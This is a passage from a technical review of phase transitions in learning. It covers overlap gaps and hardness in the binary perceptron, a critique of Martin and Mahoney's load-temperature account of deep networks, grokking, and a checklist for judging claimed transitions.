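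Students from dense regions generalise better than typical ones, probably because a student surrounded by many others resembles their average. A simulation using reinforced AMP, which tends to find students in dense regions, should therefore give a smaller error than the theoretical value of 0.31 for a Gibbs student at α = 1.

### The overlap gap property

Dense regions break up as the load increases, and the overlap gap property can detect this. The model has an overlap gap if, for some range of q, no group of m students can all fit the same data while every pair in the group has overlap q. Students that fit the data are then either very similar or clearly different.

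An overlap gap prevents any stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly, from always finding a student that fits the training data. For m = 2, the argument starts by assuming that a stable algorithm can do this. If the training examples are replaced a few at a time until all are new, the overlap between the current output and the first one starts at 1 and ends at a low value, because the first and last training sets share no examples. The overlap changes in small steps, so at some point it must lie inside the forbidden range, which is a contradiction. The full proof also has to exclude overlaps in this range for pairs of students that fit different training sets. Many algorithms are stable, including AMP and some versions of gradient descent with noise.

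Malatesta and colleagues used the replica method to calculate where the gap starts in the teacher-student binary perceptron. They did this for groups of different sizes m and took the lowest result, α ≈ 1.154. A gap for small groups implies one for larger groups, so the true threshold can't rise with m. The calculated threshold does rise once m is large enough, so replica symmetry must fail there. 1.154 is therefore an upper limit, and the gap may open at a somewhat lower load.

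The square-wave perceptron is a more extreme case. In the limit of very narrow stripes, *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* finds that the gap for groups of m students begins at a load of at most 1/m. Since m can be arbitrarily large, there is a gap at any positive load, both with a teacher and with random labels. Many students still fit the data below α = 1, but stable algorithms can't find them. This makes the model interesting for cryptography, which needs functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

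The paper also reports tests of reinforced AMP on random labels, using 4,000 weights and 80 training sets per point. The number of iterations needed to find a student that fits the labels diverged at a certain load. With stripes 1.5 wide, this load agreed with the estimated start of the gap. With somewhat narrower stripes, the algorithm failed at loads below the estimated start of the gap. The estimate assumes replica symmetry, so the discrepancy may come from the calculation rather than from an additional obstacle.

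### Allowing some training errors

Malatesta and colleagues found that a positive temperature does not make the binary perceptron easier to train for typical students. If the loss counts training errors, isolated students dominate the Gibbs distribution at every finite temperature in an infinitely large network. At finite N, a rough estimate is that isolation sets in at a temperature proportional to N^(1/4)/√(ln N). This temperature increases only about fourfold when N goes from a thousand to a million, which may be why small networks in early simulations agreed with equilibrium theory at high temperature.

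The isolation arises because the loss jumps at the decision boundary, so flipping a single weight adds about √N full errors.

A smoother loss can keep isolated students from dominating. Let s be the weighted sum multiplied by the label, so that s is negative for a misclassified example, and let the penalty for such an example be (−s)^γ. Counting errors corresponds to γ = 0. Malatesta and colleagues find that, at positive temperature, isolated students dominate for γ below 1/2 but not for γ above 1/2. At zero temperature, any training error is again forbidden, and isolated students dominate again. Preventing this requires a loss that favours students that classify the examples by a wide margin, such as one that gives each correctly classified example a weight of s^γ with γ greater than 1. Other glassy states may still appear with either loss, so neither guarantees that training succeeds.

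Temperature is more useful for reaching dense regions. The overlap gap begins at a higher load if an algorithm may misclassify some of the training examples, and this load rises with the fraction allowed. Reinforced AMP showed the same trend on random labels, in tests with 8,000 weights and 60 training sets.

The temperature has to be chosen carefully. One test used 1,000 weights and 900 random labels. This load of 0.9 is above the storage limit of 0.833, so no student could be expected to fit every label, and the target was a training error of 2.5 per cent. Of the temperatures tried, only T = 0.25 reached this target within 10,000 iterations, and the algorithm's updates diverged at zero temperature. Lowering the temperature gradually did not substantially improve the results.

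With a teacher, the dense region moves at α ≈ 1.154 to students that make a few training errors but still generalise well. At α = 1.3, Malatesta and colleagues calculated the error of a student that belongs to a group of three with mutual overlaps of 0.98. It was lower than the error of a typical student at every temperature they plotted, and it rose only gradually with temperature. Parts of these curves, including the whole zero-temperature curve at this load, have negative entropy and so describe students that do not exist. The simulations gave stronger evidence, with reinforced AMP at a positive temperature reaching well-generalising students throughout the hard phase.

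The following table combines these results for the binary perceptron. Malatesta and colleagues use 1.249 instead of 1.245 for the load at which the teacher becomes the only student that fits the data.

| Load α | Students that fit all the data | What known efficient algorithms find |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.15 | Exponentially many, a few of them in dense regions | A student with no training errors, but not the teacher |
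| 1.15 to 1.245 | Exponentially many, in isolated clusters | A student with some training errors that generalises well |
| 1.245 to 1.492 | Only the teacher | A student with some training errors that generalises well |
| Above 1.492 | Only the teacher | The teacher |

Rounding the output of plain AMP already gives a binary student with an error of about 0.20 at α = 1.3, so not all of the good generalisation in the hard phase comes from the new method. But the results show that requiring a perfect fit can be a mistake, because for α between 1.15 and 1.492 an algorithm that tolerates some training errors finds a useful student where one that accepts only zero training error finds none.

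### Why the region counts as hard

Nobody has proved that finding the teacher at loads between 1.245 and 1.492 takes more than polynomial time. The main evidence that it does is that very different algorithms fail below the same load. In problems of this kind, belief propagation fails below the spinodal, and so do variants of spectral methods, which look for the teacher in the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data. Numerical evidence suggests the same for replicated simulated annealing, a Monte Carlo method that runs several coupled students at once.

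The overlap gap supports the claim of hardness mainly below a load of 1.245, where many students fit the data. It doesn't rule out finding the teacher above that load. An algorithm that returned the teacher for every training set would be perfectly stable, since replacing the examples would not change its output.

XOR-SAT is a known exception to the general pattern. Each of its constraints fixes whether the sum of a few binary variables is even or odd. The problem has an overlap gap and a metastable state that traps message passing, but Gaussian elimination solves it quickly because the constraints are linear equations. Elimination does not work for a perceptron because the labels give only inequalities. Still, XOR-SAT shows that an algorithm that exploits a problem's special structure can solve it easily even when all the usual algorithms fail.

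Progress on the random-label problem is a further reason for caution. In *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*, Zhang and Li (2026) analysed an algorithm that is neither stable nor online (an online algorithm fixes the weights one by one and never revises them). It lets each weight take any value between −1 and 1. In each round, it picks a random direction and finds the point furthest in that direction that satisfies all the constraints with some margin. Weights that have reached +1 or −1 stay fixed, and the next round adjusts the others using a smaller margin. After a few rounds, a separate procedure sets the remaining weights to +1 or −1.

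Numerical evaluation of their theory indicates that this algorithm works at a load of 0.60. The best earlier guarantee was about 0.327, for an online algorithm, and no online algorithm works above 0.367. In practice, message passing works up to about 0.74, but this has not been proved. Zhang and Li also note that stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated solutions, and *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) addresses the same limitation for online algorithms. None of these results is about recovering a teacher. In July 2026, Malatesta and colleagues still described the teacher as unreachable by algorithms at loads between 1.249 and 1.492.

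The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not change this assessment. Under the hypothesis, 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses with three variables each, takes exponential time in the worst case. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports algorithms that solve it for n variables in time 2 to a power of order n log log n/√(log n), which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. The hard phase is defined by the lack of a known polynomial-time algorithm for typical random data.

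It is also not obvious that the speed-up carries over to perceptrons. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that a problem benefits only if it can be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables, and that n log n variables are already too many. Each example in a perceptron involves all N weights, and a straightforward translation needs about N extra variables for each example to add them up. If the number of examples is proportional to N, the translation has about N² variables, and the new algorithms would take longer than checking all 2^N students one by one.

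## Applying the theory to deep networks

The transitions of a perceptron may not carry over to a deep network, which has many layers of weights and learns from real data. The best-known attempt to connect the two began with an experiment on random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. A small version of the Inception network fitted every training label and classified 86 to 89 per cent of new images correctly, depending on the regularisation. Zhang and colleagues then gave every training image a random label and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still fitted every label, but its accuracy on new images was 9.8 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

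The storage problem makes the perfect fit less surprising. A spherical perceptron can fit random labels up to a load of 2 examples per weight, and this network, with 1.65 million weights, had a load of only 0.03. Smith (2018), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reports the same memorisation in linear models with fewer than a thousand parameters and concludes that there is "no need to rethink anything". The perceptron does not explain why the network generalises well when trained on the true labels. A student perceptron with the same load would be wrong on about 49 per cent of new inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still calls the combination of a perfect fit and good generalisation a puzzle.

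### Martin and Mahoney's proposal

In 2017, Martin and Mahoney suggested that randomising the labels pushes a deep network across a phase boundary. They treated the network as a black box with two controls, a load α and a temperature T. If m_rand of the m training labels are random, only the others carry information about the rule, so the effective load is

α = (m − m_rand)/N,

where N is the network's "effective capacity". The temperature comes from the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the weights jitter as they would at a positive temperature. Martin and Mahoney proposed that stopping the training earlier corresponds to a higher T, without specifying the formula.

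They illustrated the idea with a path from A to B to C in the plane of α and T. The table below gives invented numbers for this path, including the critical loads, for a network with N = 10,000 and 20,000 examples.

| Point | Change | Load α | T | Critical load at this T | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean labels, long training | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Good |
| B | 6,000 labels randomised | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Poor |
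| C | Training stopped earlier | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Good |

Martin and Mahoney drew a second path, on which the network starts at too high a temperature and has to train for longer to recover. For example, with the same invented boundary, the critical load is 1.8 at T = 1.5. Randomising 6,000 labels ruins the generalisation of a network at that temperature, and cooling the network to T = 1 restores it.

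The path through C requires the critical load to fall as the temperature rises. In the binary perceptron with clean labels, the critical load rises with temperature, so heating would take the student further from the good phase. Wrong labels make the proposal more plausible, because Thériault's associative memories have a boundary of the required shape when the data are noisy. But the path from B to C depends on the low-temperature side of that boundary, which is the least reliable part of Thériault's calculation.

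### Wrong labels and missing labels

With two classes, a random label is correct half the time, so randomising a fraction f of the labels flips a fraction p = f/2 of them. Martin and Mahoney's formula is exact in the high-temperature limit, because flipped labels there multiply a perceptron's effective load by 1 − 2p = 1 − f.

At lower temperatures, randomising a fraction f of the labels no longer multiplies the effective number of clean examples by 1 − f. For a spherical perceptron with a small load and a temperature that matches the noise, the factor is (1 − f)², so randomising 30 per cent of 20,000 labels leaves the equivalent of 9,800 clean examples instead of 14,000.

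The formula fails completely for a binary perceptron at T = 0. With 10,000 weights and 15,000 examples, 10 per cent of which have randomised labels, the effective load is 1.35. This is above the critical value of 1.245, so the teacher should be the only student with no training errors. But the teacher disagrees with about 750 of the labels, and the annealed count shows that almost certainly no student fits them all. If the 1,500 randomised examples were deleted instead, the teacher would fit all the rest. Wrong labels do more harm than missing ones because training pushes the student to fit them.

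Deep networks have enough capacity to fit wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues randomised different fractions of the CIFAR10 labels and got zero training error every time. The test error rose steadily with the fraction, up to the 90 per cent expected from guessing. If the load had crossed a critical value, the test error should have jumped, and Martin and Mahoney thought that randomising 10 per cent of the labels might be enough to cause this. A finite network blurs the jump, but the blurring should be slight with 1.65 million weights. The experiment is therefore evidence against a sharp transition as label quality changes, at least for these networks and images.

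### The meaning of N

If N is the number of weights, which is the natural choice, the load for clean CIFAR10 data is 0.03, yet the network generalises well. The labels contain about 166,000 bits in total, or a tenth of a bit per weight. That is too little information to determine all the weights, so good generalisation evidently doesn't require it. A random teacher with the student's architecture uses every weight, whereas sorting photographs into ten classes may need a much simpler function.

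Martin and Mahoney avoid this problem by using an effective capacity N, which they argue grows in proportion to m because deep networks can fit random labels on however many examples they receive. But if so, adding clean data doesn't change the load m/N, and only label noise can. Unlike the critical load of a perceptron, the formula then can't predict how many examples a network needs.

### Training time as a temperature

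At equilibrium, the Gibbs distribution depends on the data and the temperature but not on the student's initial weights. Martin and Mahoney justify their temperature with the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, under which the size of a system's random fluctuations at equilibrium determines how it responds to a small push.

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, tested this for a linear student that learns from a linear teacher by stochastic gradient descent. With more examples than weights, the theorem holds. With fewer, it fails. A small push to the weights never fades completely, and the fraction that remains after unlimited training is 1 − α, where α is the number of examples per weight. The final error therefore depends on where the student started. If v is the variance of the initial weights, the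 teacher's weights have variance 1 and the label noise has variance σ², the squared error on new noisy examples tends to

(1 − α)(1 + v) + σ²/(1 − α).

Simulations with 1,000 examples matched the theory. No equilibrium temperature can describe such a student, because two students with the same data and the same training noise end up with different errors if their initial weights differ in size. Martin and Mahoney themselves list the size of the initial weights as a temperature-like control in a later version of their paper. That is reasonable as a description of a useful knob, but it departs from what temperature means in the Gibbs distribution. (The calculation assumes no weight decay, which would slowly erase the memory of the initial weights.)

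Early stopping also had less effect in the original experiments than Martin and Mahoney suggest when they describe it as the only control with a substantial regularising effect. On ImageNet, stopping at the best moment would have raised the test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' unregularised network from 59.8 to 63.2 per cent, while adding randomly altered copies of the training images raised it to 73.0 per cent. On CIFAR10 they saw no potential benefit from early stopping. These runs used the true labels, and early stopping may help more with noisy ones. Weight decay did stop one of their networks, AlexNet, from fitting random labels on CIFAR10.

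### Continuous weights and real inputs

Deep networks have continuous weights, and the plain perceptron with continuous weights has no transition. Martin and Mahoney argue that a transition depends on very few students having an error just above the minimum, and doesn't require discrete weights. They cite committee machines, parity machines and the reversed wedge as models with sudden learning. Schwarze and Hertz's large committee machines support this argument, since their generalisation error jumps even with continuous weights.

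Their evidence that deep networks also have few students near the minimum is weak. They cite a histogram of how many networks reach each value of the loss, which resembles that of a random energy model, a simple spin glass. But the counting argument depends on a histogram of the generalisation errors of all possible students before training, and neither histogram can be derived from the other.

The theory also assumes inputs that favour no direction. Biehl calls this in a sense a worst case, because all the information about the rule is then in the labels. Unlabelled photographs of cats already resemble one another, and a region with few images may separate them from photographs of trucks. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this structure in the training times. Their network began to fit random labels sooner when they replaced the images with random pixels. They suggest that random inputs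 lie further apart, which makes it easier to give each one an arbitrary label. We therefore shouldn't expect a critical load calculated for random inputs to hold for images, even with the same architecture.

Martin and Mahoney called their explanation qualitative and warned against using it for broad claims about realistic networks, which have many more than two settings. They conjectured that "every" deep network has such a phase diagram, but said this was hard to evaluate, partly because published results depended on many settings and were often not reproducible. Eight years later, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) went further in *SETOL*, writing that statistical mechanics "only offers qualitative analogies" for large modern networks.

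### Varying load and temperature in real networks

The two kinds of control have nevertheless proved useful for organising experiments. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of networks while varying two settings at a time, one load-like and one temperature-like. In their standard experiment, they trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR10 with different batch sizes, and averaged the results for each combination over five runs. Smaller batches make the training steps noisier, so they count as a higher temperature. A wider network has fewer examples per weight, so their load axis runs in the opposite direction to α.

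They found two fairly sharp borders. At one, the training loss drops more than tenfold as the temperature falls, and the loss surface around the trained network becomes flat. The other depends on mode connectivity, which measures whether a low-loss path joins two independently trained networks. Barriers separate narrow networks but not wide ones, and test accuracy improves significantly only on the connected side. Independently trained networks also start to give similar outputs, but this change is a smooth crossover. The best test accuracy lies beyond it.

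The borders were drawn from the training loss and the shape of the loss surface, not from jumps in the generalisation error. Width is also one of the axes, so the standard diagram can't show whether a border becomes sharper in larger networks, as a true transition should. The direction of the effect also differs from the perceptron's, because the best networks had the fewest examples per weight. In the teacher-student model, a larger student has a larger teacher and so more to learn, whereas CIFAR10 stays the same however wide the network is.

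With 10 per cent of the labels randomised, a band of poor test accuracy appeared along the border where the training loss drops. Yang and colleagues identify it as double descent, the interpolation peak of the linear perceptron, and regard it as a "bad fluctuation" between two phases. When the number of training images was varied by a factor of ten, performance generally improved with more data, but the same kind of peak appeared with and without random labels. More random labels made the networks more poorly connected.

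One of their results does resemble the step from B to C. When narrow networks were trained on partly random labels, small batches gave the best test accuracy while leaving the training loss well above zero. Large batches brought the loss almost to zero but gave worse accuracy. Raising the temperature at a fixed load therefore helped, as Martin and Mahoney's diagram predicts. But the effect appeared only when the learning rate stayed constant during training, and Yang and colleagues attribute it to cold networks exploring too little of the loss surface, which can happen without crossing an equilibrium phase boundary.

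Martin and Hinrichs varied the same settings in a much smaller network with three layers. They repeatedly halved the batch size from 32 to 1 and, in a separate series, raised the learning rate from its default to 32 times that value. The test error fell steadily until the batch size reached 2 or the learning rate reached 16 times the default. At a batch size of 1 or a learning rate 32 times the default, both training and test error rose sharply and varied much more between the five random starts. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that the network had entered a glassy state from which it could not relax.

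That interpretation fits the perceptron badly. A batch size of 1 is the hottest setting in the series, but spin glasses form at low temperature. Steps too large for training to settle in a minimum would also raise the training error. The settings are a factor of two apart, so a jump can't be distinguished from a steep rise. The experiments also varied the learning rate or the batch size, not the amount of data.

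Other researchers apply the language of phases to practical problems or to different control parameters. *MD tree* (2024) treats learning rate and batch size as temperature-like settings and uses measures of the loss surface to diagnose what is wrong with a trained network. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, use the strength of weight decay to probe the error surface. They trace the transitions they find to saddle points, where the loss surface curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) defines a phase transition as any sufficiently abrupt change in how well a network separates the classes from one pass through the data to the next. One training run can contain several such transitions, none of which is a critical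 load.

### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 for small arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime. It looks like a phase transition, and the training error is zero both before and after it, as in the binary perceptron. But grokking is usually plotted against training time, with the training data fixed.

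Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a transition with the amount of data on the axis. In one of their models, the teacher's output is a linear function of the input plus a small cubic correction. The student has one layer of sigmoid-like hidden units and trains with added noise until it reaches equilibrium, so training time does not enter the theory. The result depends on the combination

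u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units, σ² the strength of the training noise and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. Below u ≈ 30.2, every hidden unit ignores the teacher's direction except for small fluctuations. At that value, a second group of units appears that is aligned with the teacher.

In the experiment, n was 3,000, d was 150, N was 700 and σ_a² was 8/700. For these values the formula gives a transition at σ² ≈ 0.18, which is where the trained networks began to learn the cubic part. Since n and σ² enter the formula only as the ratio n/σ², doubling the noise σ² doubles the number of examples required. Load and temperature combine in the same way in a perceptron at high temperature.

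Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, increasing the width, the number of inputs and the size of the data set together. The change became sharper as the networks grew. This is the best evidence of its kind for any of the networks discussed here, though the networks had only two layers and the teacher was very simple.

"First-order" here describes single hidden units, each of which has either almost no overlap with the teacher or an overlap close to 1. The proportion of aligned units grows gradually after the transition, much as water droplets fill a compressed vapour, so the output of the whole network changes slope at the transition but does not jump. In the second model, for modular addition, the network passes through this mixed phase as the noise σ² is reduced from about 0.227 to 0.175, and the error falls by only 30 per cent.

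The theory also leaves out the delay in generalisation that defines grokking. It replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. In the modular addition model, the training set already contains every pair of numbers, so no pairs remain for testing. Rubin and colleagues say that the approximation "washes out" the generalisation effects of grokking but keeps the underlying change in the hidden units. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites their work as showing that two states exchange stability as regularisation or training time increases, although only the amount of data, the noise and the width drive the transition that Rubin and colleagues calculated.

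#### Delays without a transition

A network can take a long time to generalise even when there is no barrier. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Its loss has a single minimum, so it cannot have a metastable state.

The linear student from Li and Goldenfeld's calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose it has 0.9 examples per weight, noiseless labels, and initial weights whose variance is 100 times the teacher's. Gradient descent soon fits the data but does not change the initial weights in the tenth of directions that the data do not constrain. The squared error is then 0.1 × 101 = 10.1. A very weak weight decay slowly shrinks these remaining weights, and the error falls to about 0.1 while the training error stays close to zero. The time required is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the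 strength of the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, it is on the order of 100,000 steps.

Experiments on nonlinear networks agree with this, at least broadly. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay depends strongly on the size of the initial weights and that stronger weight decay reliably shortens it.

Without weight decay, the delay may come simply from networks scaling up their outputs. Prieto and Barsbey (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that networks keep doing this after they have fitted their data, without changing their predictions. The scaling delays generalisation, and eventually the numbers become so large that rounding errors stop the learning altogether. A more stable output function let the networks grok without regularisation, and a training rule that prevents the scaling made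 them generalise quickly. Neither change adds data, so a shortage of examples can't have caused the original delay.

#### Losing the ability to generalise

The difference between training time and amount of data is clearest when a network that has grokked gets worse again. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) distinguishes two cases. In "ungrokking", a network that generalises stops doing so when it is trained further on a data set below some critical size. This corresponds to following a perceptron's learning curve towards lower loads. In "anti-grokking", test accuracy collapses after about ten million steps without weight decay. The data set stays the same, so a critical load cannot explain the collapse. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports such a collapse for two kinds of network, one of them trained on modular addition.

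The axes for training time and number of examples coincide only if the network sees each example once. Every training step then uses new data, so a jump along one axis is also a jump along the other.

### A checklist for a claimed transition

1. Write down which quantity varies and which ones stay fixed. A jump in training time, width, learning rate or weight decay says nothing by itself about a critical amount of data. If the claim is about load, check whether N means the number of weights or some capacity that can only be measured after training.

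2. Repeat the measurement at three or more network sizes, and increase the data in proportion to whatever the theory says they should be compared with. The drop should become steeper each time, roughly in proportion to √N for a perceptron. The settings must also be close enough together to show the difference.

3. Plot individual runs before averaging them, since the mean can hide a jump.

4. Look for hysteresis by training from two starting points, as in the Monte Carlo runs. A real task has no teacher whose weights could serve as the second start, so use a network that already generalises well because it has trained on a larger data set. Different final errors on the same smaller data set suggest two competing states, but a linear network with fewer examples than weights also remembers its start, with no barrier involved. A path of low training loss between the two networks would favour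 that simpler explanation.

5. Compare the training error on both sides. In the binary perceptron at T = 0 it is zero before and after the jump. If it starts to rise from zero at the same point, the network may have reached the limit of what it can fit, and with noisy labels one should expect an interpolation peak there. If it rises suddenly at an extreme setting, the optimiser has probably failed. A change in training error does not rule out a transition, since a perceptron at positive temperature also shows one.

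6. Try to move the jump by changing something that should not matter. Higher numerical precision, a different optimiser or smaller initial weights can shift a delay in training time by a large factor. An equilibrium transition in the amount of data should stay where it is, as long as the networks train for long enough to reach equilibrium.
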